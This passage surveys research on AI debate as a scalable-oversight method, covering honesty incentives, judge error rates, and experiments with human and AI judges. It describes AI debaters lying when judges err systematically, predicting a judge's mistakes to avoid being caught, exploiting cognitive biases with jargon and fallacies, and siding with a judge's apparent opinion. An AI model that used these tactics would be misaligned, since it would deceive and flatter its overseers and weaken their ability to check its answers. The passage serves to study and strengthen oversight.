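| First: true | 0, 0 | 2p − 1, 1 − 2p |
| First: false | 1 − 2p, 2p − 1 | 0, 0 |

In both columns, honesty earns the first system 2p − 1 more than lying. Honesty is therefore strictly dominant if p is above 1/2, and lying is strictly dominant if p is below 1/2. At exactly 1/2, the reward doesn't depend on the truth.

A judge only slightly better than chance still makes honesty dominant, but the incentive is weak. Against a liar, the honest system's advantage reaches twice its standard error after about 100 contests if p is 0.6, and after about 10,000 if p is 0.51. A small outside gain from lying can outweigh this incentive. If each lie is worth an extra g to the system, p must be above (1 + g)/2 for honesty to remain dominant, so a gain of 0.1 raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.55.

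### Random and systematic error

A judge can be accurate on average and still favor lies on some questions. Suppose the honest debater wins 90% of the time on nine tenths of the questions and 20% of the time on the rest. Honesty then wins 83% of the time overall, and a debater that cannot tell the two groups apart does best by always being honest. A debater that can tell them apart gains 0.6 per contest by lying on the second group.

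Majority votes reduce independent errors but make systematic ones worse. A majority of 101 independent judges is right about 98% of the time if each is right 60% of the time, but only about 2% of the time if each is right 40% of the time.

Even different AI models tend to make the same mistakes when judging. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best jury of three models judged 89.61% of answers correctly, compared with 89.55% for the best single model. Three judges as accurate as that single model would have reached about 97% if their errors were independent.

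Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, produced an extreme case of systematic error. They had Claude Sonnet 4 judge debates about science and technology, after instructing it to start from either a true or a false belief about the general topic. It chose the correct statement 93% of the time when it started from the true belief and 8% of the time when it started from the false one. The average, about 51%, looks like guessing, but a debater who knew the judge's starting belief would have had a strong reason to lie to the second group. (The judge may partly have been following its instructions rather than weighing the arguments.)

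Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that human judges' biases can lead to systematic errors in oversight. Even a judge that updates its beliefs correctly on what the debaters reveal can favor a false answer because it sees too little, as in Kovařík and Carey's feature debate.

Training also makes systematic errors matter more over time. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimization concentrates an AI system's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose a system makes two kinds of mistake equally often, and reviewers catch 95% of one kind and 20% of the other. If training removes exactly the mistakes that reviewers catch, 94% of those left are of the second kind.

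### Errors at the bottom of an argument

FBS debate asks a person to judge only a leaf, a small claim at the bottom of the argument. In the earlier example, each run had a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a false answer, so 293 runs had a 99% chance of exposing it. If failing a single run is enough to reject an answer, repeating the debate works only when the person makes almost no mistakes.

Suppose the person is wrong about 1% of leaves, at random. The probability that an honest debater is wrongly caught at least once in 293 runs is

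1 − 0.99²⁹³ ≈ 95%.

For an honest debater to survive all 293 runs 95% of the time, the person could be wrong about only one leaf in 5,700.

The developer can compare rates of being caught instead. An honest debater loses 1% of runs. A liar loses when the run reaches a false leaf and the person judges it correctly, or when it reaches a true leaf and the person gets it wrong:

1/64 × 99% + 63/64 × 1% ≈ 2.5%.

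Telling a 1% rate from a 2.5% rate, with a 1% chance of error either way, takes about 1,500 runs, roughly five times as many as with a perfect judge. Deeper arguments make the problem worse. With five levels, the chance of reaching a false leaf falls to 1 in 1,024, and the developer needs about 245,000 runs instead of the 4,700 needed with a perfect judge.

Purely random errors shrink the liar's disadvantage but never reverse it. Systematic errors can, because the leaves in an honest argument may be harder to judge than those in a dishonest one. Let c be the chance that a run reaches a false leaf and e the person's error rate. In the worst case, the liar makes all its true leaves so easy that the person never gets them wrong, and is caught only at rate c(1 − e). The honest debater, whose leaves are harder, is wrongly caught at rate e. Honesty has the advantage only if

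e < c(1 − e), or equivalently e < c/(1 + c).

With ρ = 4, the limits are:

| Levels | Chance of reaching a false leaf | Highest tolerable leaf error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 4 | 20% |
| 2 | 1 in 16 | 5.9% |
| 3 | 1 in 64 | 1.5% |
| 4 | 1 in 256 | 0.39% |
| 5 | 1 in 1,024 | 0.10% |

At the limit, honesty and lying do equally well, so the incentive to be honest is useful only if the leaf error is small compared with the chance of catching a lie. Each extra level lets the debaters handle a larger argument but requires a judge about four times as reliable.

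If Alice can predict the person's mistakes, her best strategy is to give the answers the person will give. For example, if 49 of 99 papers support a claim and the person wrongly believes that 17 others do too, Alice can report 66 without being caught. This is not dishonesty under the theorems about debate because, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out, they define correctness by human judgments. The guarantees therefore concern honesty about what people would say, as in market making.

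### Accepting a claim after enough checks

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* instead treats the person as a checker who may slip. In its running example, an AI system claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and the organizer checks randomly chosen requirements. Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check carried out correctly, and r the lowest chance that the person carries it out correctly. Even if every botched check counts as a pass, a false claim passes with probability at most

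q̄ = 1 − r(1 − q).

The organizer starts with an evidence value of 1 and divides it by q̄ after each passed check. A failed check sets the value to zero and ends the review with a rejection. The organizer accepts the claim once the value reaches 1/δ. A false claim passes each check with probability at most q̄, so the value doesn't rise on average. Because it starts at 1 and is never negative, it reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. The organizer therefore accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, however the AI system adapts its answers.

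Every check is another chance for a true claim to fail. Suppose that δ is 1%, that the person carries out 99% of checks correctly, and that the AI system always responds adequately. If each check exposes a false claim half the time, seven passes are enough, and the organizer accepts a true claim with probability at least 93%. If each check exposes a false claim 1 time in 64, as in the FBS example, the organizer needs 296 passes, and the guaranteed probability of accepting a true claim falls to 5%.

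Several small checks can still be better than one large one. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* compares multiplying two matrices directly with running five random tests of a claimed product. Under its assumptions about human effort, direct multiplication may lead a person to accept a false product up to 6.2% of the time, and the five tests lower that limit to 3.3%. They also slightly lower the guaranteed chance of accepting a true product, from 93.8% to 91.1%. Because the reliability figures are assumed, the example shows when small checks could help but doesn't establish that they help real reviewers.

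### The judge as a player

The calculations so far use a fixed error rate for the judge. But judges also choose how to rule, and the debaters learn to respond to that choice. In *How should AI debate be judged?* (2020), Abram Demski asked which way of ruling would reward honesty, and argued that the obvious one, ruling for the answer that seems more likely to be true, can fail to do so.

The problem is easiest to see late in training, when the debater who answers first usually tells the truth. Suppose it is honest 95% of the time, and its opponent produces a convincing refutation of 80% of false answers and 16% of true ones. Even after a convincing refutation, the answer has only a 21% chance of being false, so a judge who wants to be right will always rule for the first debater. The judge is then right 95% of the time, but the first debater wins whether or not it lies.

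A judge who rules against every convincingly refuted answer is right only 84% of the time. This less accurate judge still gives the better incentive, because an honest answer wins 84% of the time and a lie only 20%. Like the checker in the inspection game, the judge has to commit to the rule, since abandoning it would make the verdicts more accurate for as long as the first debater stayed honest.

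Demski also worried about early training. Suppose the debaters must add up a long list of numbers for a judge who can add only two at a time. They are supposed to keep halving the list until the judge can check a sum. But a judge who doesn't yet trust either debater learns little from their claims about the halves, and so has no reason to reward them for dividing the list.

Paul Christiano, a co-inventor of debate, replied by proposing a more structured rule. If the debaters disagree about a subclaim, the rest of the debate covers only that subclaim, and the judge decides the whole debate on it. The judge treats an unchallenged statement as one that the debater who made it could have defended in the time left. A debater who justifies its answer then beats one who refuses to. Christiano left open how much a judge should infer from a statement that survives a debate of a given length.

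Vanessa Kosoy preferred judges who state their honest opinion. The developer would first train the debaters on human debates, then reward each one with the judge's probability for its answer minus the probability for its opponent's. Demski objected that this gives no training signal if both debaters pick the same answer. Rohin Shah suggested drawing new answers whenever that happens. Demski also considered hiding which debater answered first, so that the judge could not just trust the first one. By the end of the exchange, Demski thought a somewhat complex mechanism could solve the problem of the judge's expectations.

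A follow-up post, *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, relies on the assumption that every bad argument, including every bad counterargument, has a counterargument that exposes it. Even if this is right, the obfuscated arguments described earlier show that a debater with limited computing power may be unable to find that counterargument.

### Measuring whether truth pays

Because an accurate judge can give a poor incentive, accuracy alone is not a good test of a protocol. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose the agent score difference:

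log(probability the judge gives the true answer when the agent argues for it) − log(probability the judge gives the false answer when the agent argues for that).

If the judge believes a truthful agent with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the score difference is about 0.29. A judge who believes everything would be quite accurate with current models, since these models mostly argue for the right answer when they can choose which answer to defend. But the score difference would be zero, because a lie would do just as well as the truth. In the contest between two reporters, a positive score difference means p is above 1/2.

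Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested several protocols on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and stronger models from 2024 as the agents. Their version of the measure, based on the Brier score, equals twice the difference between the two probabilities, so it ranges from −2 to 2.

| Protocol | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Debate | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge alone, with the agent rewarded for agreeing | 1.24 |
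| One agent argues, and the judge asks no questions | 1.23 |
| Consultancy | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Telling the truth scored higher than lying under every protocol, but debate improved on the unaided judge by less than 0.2, and consultancy did far worse than giving the judge no help. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that the exchange of questions and answers makes the judge easier to manipulate.

These are averages over a small set of fairly easy questions, so they could hide cases where lying works better than honesty. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues recommend looking at a protocol's worst scores as well. The agents were also prompted to argue for one side instead of learning which side was more rewarding.

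### Debate before weaker judges

In early experiments, the debaters often had information that the judge lacked. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), debaters read a story and argued about it before judges who could not read it. Human judges were more accurate than AI judges under every protocol. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with consultancy and with judges who answered alone. Debate had little advantage over judges answering alone when the judge could see everything the debaters saw.

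More recent experiments show when debate can help even without hidden information. Elasky and colleagues compared debate with consultancy for five pairs of models on code and logic problems. In the three pairs where debate helped, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often, while their rate of rejecting correct answers hardly changed. This strengthens the incentive to be honest, since every wrong answer the judge accepts earns a reward. In the other two pairs, the judges checked the answers themselves much less often after a critic had objected, and they summarized the objection instead of checking it.

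Carro and colleagues tested human and AI judges, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both sides. They chose topics unfamiliar to most people and recruited participants so that about half started with a false belief. The AI judges in this table had no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Group of people, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
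| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The change shows whether debate helped the judge, but the debaters' incentives depend on p, which the last column estimates. Debate may have made Claude Sonnet 4 less accurate (the drop was not statistically significant), but it still chose the correct answer 79% of the time. With debate, Gemma, a much smaller model, no longer chose the correct answer clearly more often than the wrong one.

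For individual people, the improvement was statistically significant, but whether truth wins more than half the time is less certain. The percentages imply 92 judges, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 47% to 67% for truth's win rate. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that honesty would be dominant with such a judge.

Letting judges discuss the case was no substitute for voting. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models with different personas, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. Carro and colleagues changed the models and the personas together, so either could explain the difference.

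### How the gap in ability matters

The evidence on larger gaps between debaters and judges is mixed. Engels and colleagues found that oversight succeeds less often as the overseen system gets stronger, but in an experiment by Sudhir and colleagues, more persuasive debaters were associated with a larger advantage for truth. Both can be true, because skill helps an honest debater explain the truth but also makes a lie harder for a weak judge to recognize. Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best with a moderate gap. Human judges don't fit this pattern well, since they benefited from debate even though their gap was presumably the largest.

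Training gives the debaters time to find the judge's weaknesses. In Kenton and colleagues' Google DeepMind experiment, described earlier, the solver exploited a weaker judge sooner, but an extra round of debate could compensate. The word limit that kept critics from winning by length also left an honest critic less room to explain a subtle error.

### Arguments that exploit the judge

A debater can also change p by the way it argues. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) generated debates about four detective stories, with one side accusing the culprit and the other accusing an innocent suspect. They rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a bias, using jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or repeated emphasis on an early piece of information. Each of 369 people then judged one debate.

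The tactics moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them (95% confidence interval: 2.9 to 14.2). Liu and colleagues could not establish an effect for any single tactic. They kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the average is for tactics chosen for their effect, which training would also select.

If the true answer won 57% of plain debates, a shift of this size in the liar's favor would reduce that to about 48% and make lying the better choice. The side defending the true answer could regain the advantage by using the same tactics. A debater might then do best by giving the true answer and defending it with a deliberate fallacy. The judge would reach the right verdict, but the strategy would not be honest as defined here, because the definition requires honesty at every step.

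A lie may not need special tactics to mislead a judge. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 AI judges that evaluate images and text. The judges rejected wrong answers 12.7 percentage points less often on average when a plain explanation was added, and 12.5 points less often when deliberate persuasion was used. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation, so some recent models may resist this effect.

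In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) recorded models' views on subjective questions before having them debate, and found that the models were more persuasive when they defended those views. Yet in direct comparisons, arguments against the models' own views received higher ratings for quality, so a judge who rewards the better-looking argument could reward the less sincere one. When the models could choose a side, they tended to pick the one that matched the judge's apparent opinion over their own. A model trying to win would be expected to do this, although the experiment did not train the models to win.

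### Letting the challenger discount some judgments

A developer who expects systematic errors but doesn't know where they are can require arguments that survive some wrong judgments. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, proposes such a rule for a debate in which Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions. Bob may choose any set of questions up to that fraction and replace the human answers with any others. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win in equilibrium exactly when she has an argument that survives every such replacement. Like the stability conditions in earlier protocols, this rule adds safety but rejects true claims whose arguments are fragile.

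To let Bob choose such a large set in practice, the post suggests saving a copy of him before the debate starts. The copy decides which questions to reject, and the developer tests it on random questions to check that it does not reject too many. Bob would then have to anticipate a great deal in advance, and the post leaves this problem open.

The fraction ε also depends on which questions the developer counts. A person who errs on 1% of a million ordinary questions gets 10,000 wrong. If debaters learned to end every argument on one of those 10,000, the judge would always be wrong. A commenter argued that the human judgments relevant to any one claim may be a tiny fraction of all questions, so Bob could replace every one of them and defeat any argument Alice makes.

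Measuring errors on the questions that trained debaters ask would address both problems, but the developer would then have to show that people are reliable on those questions. Another commenter asked how anyone could measure that reliability without knowing the right answers. One reply was to compare people's usual judgments with those of expert teams given much more time. Another was to raise ε until the protocol stops being useful and then lower it slightly, which bases the margin on what keeps the protocol useful rather than on how often people are wrong.
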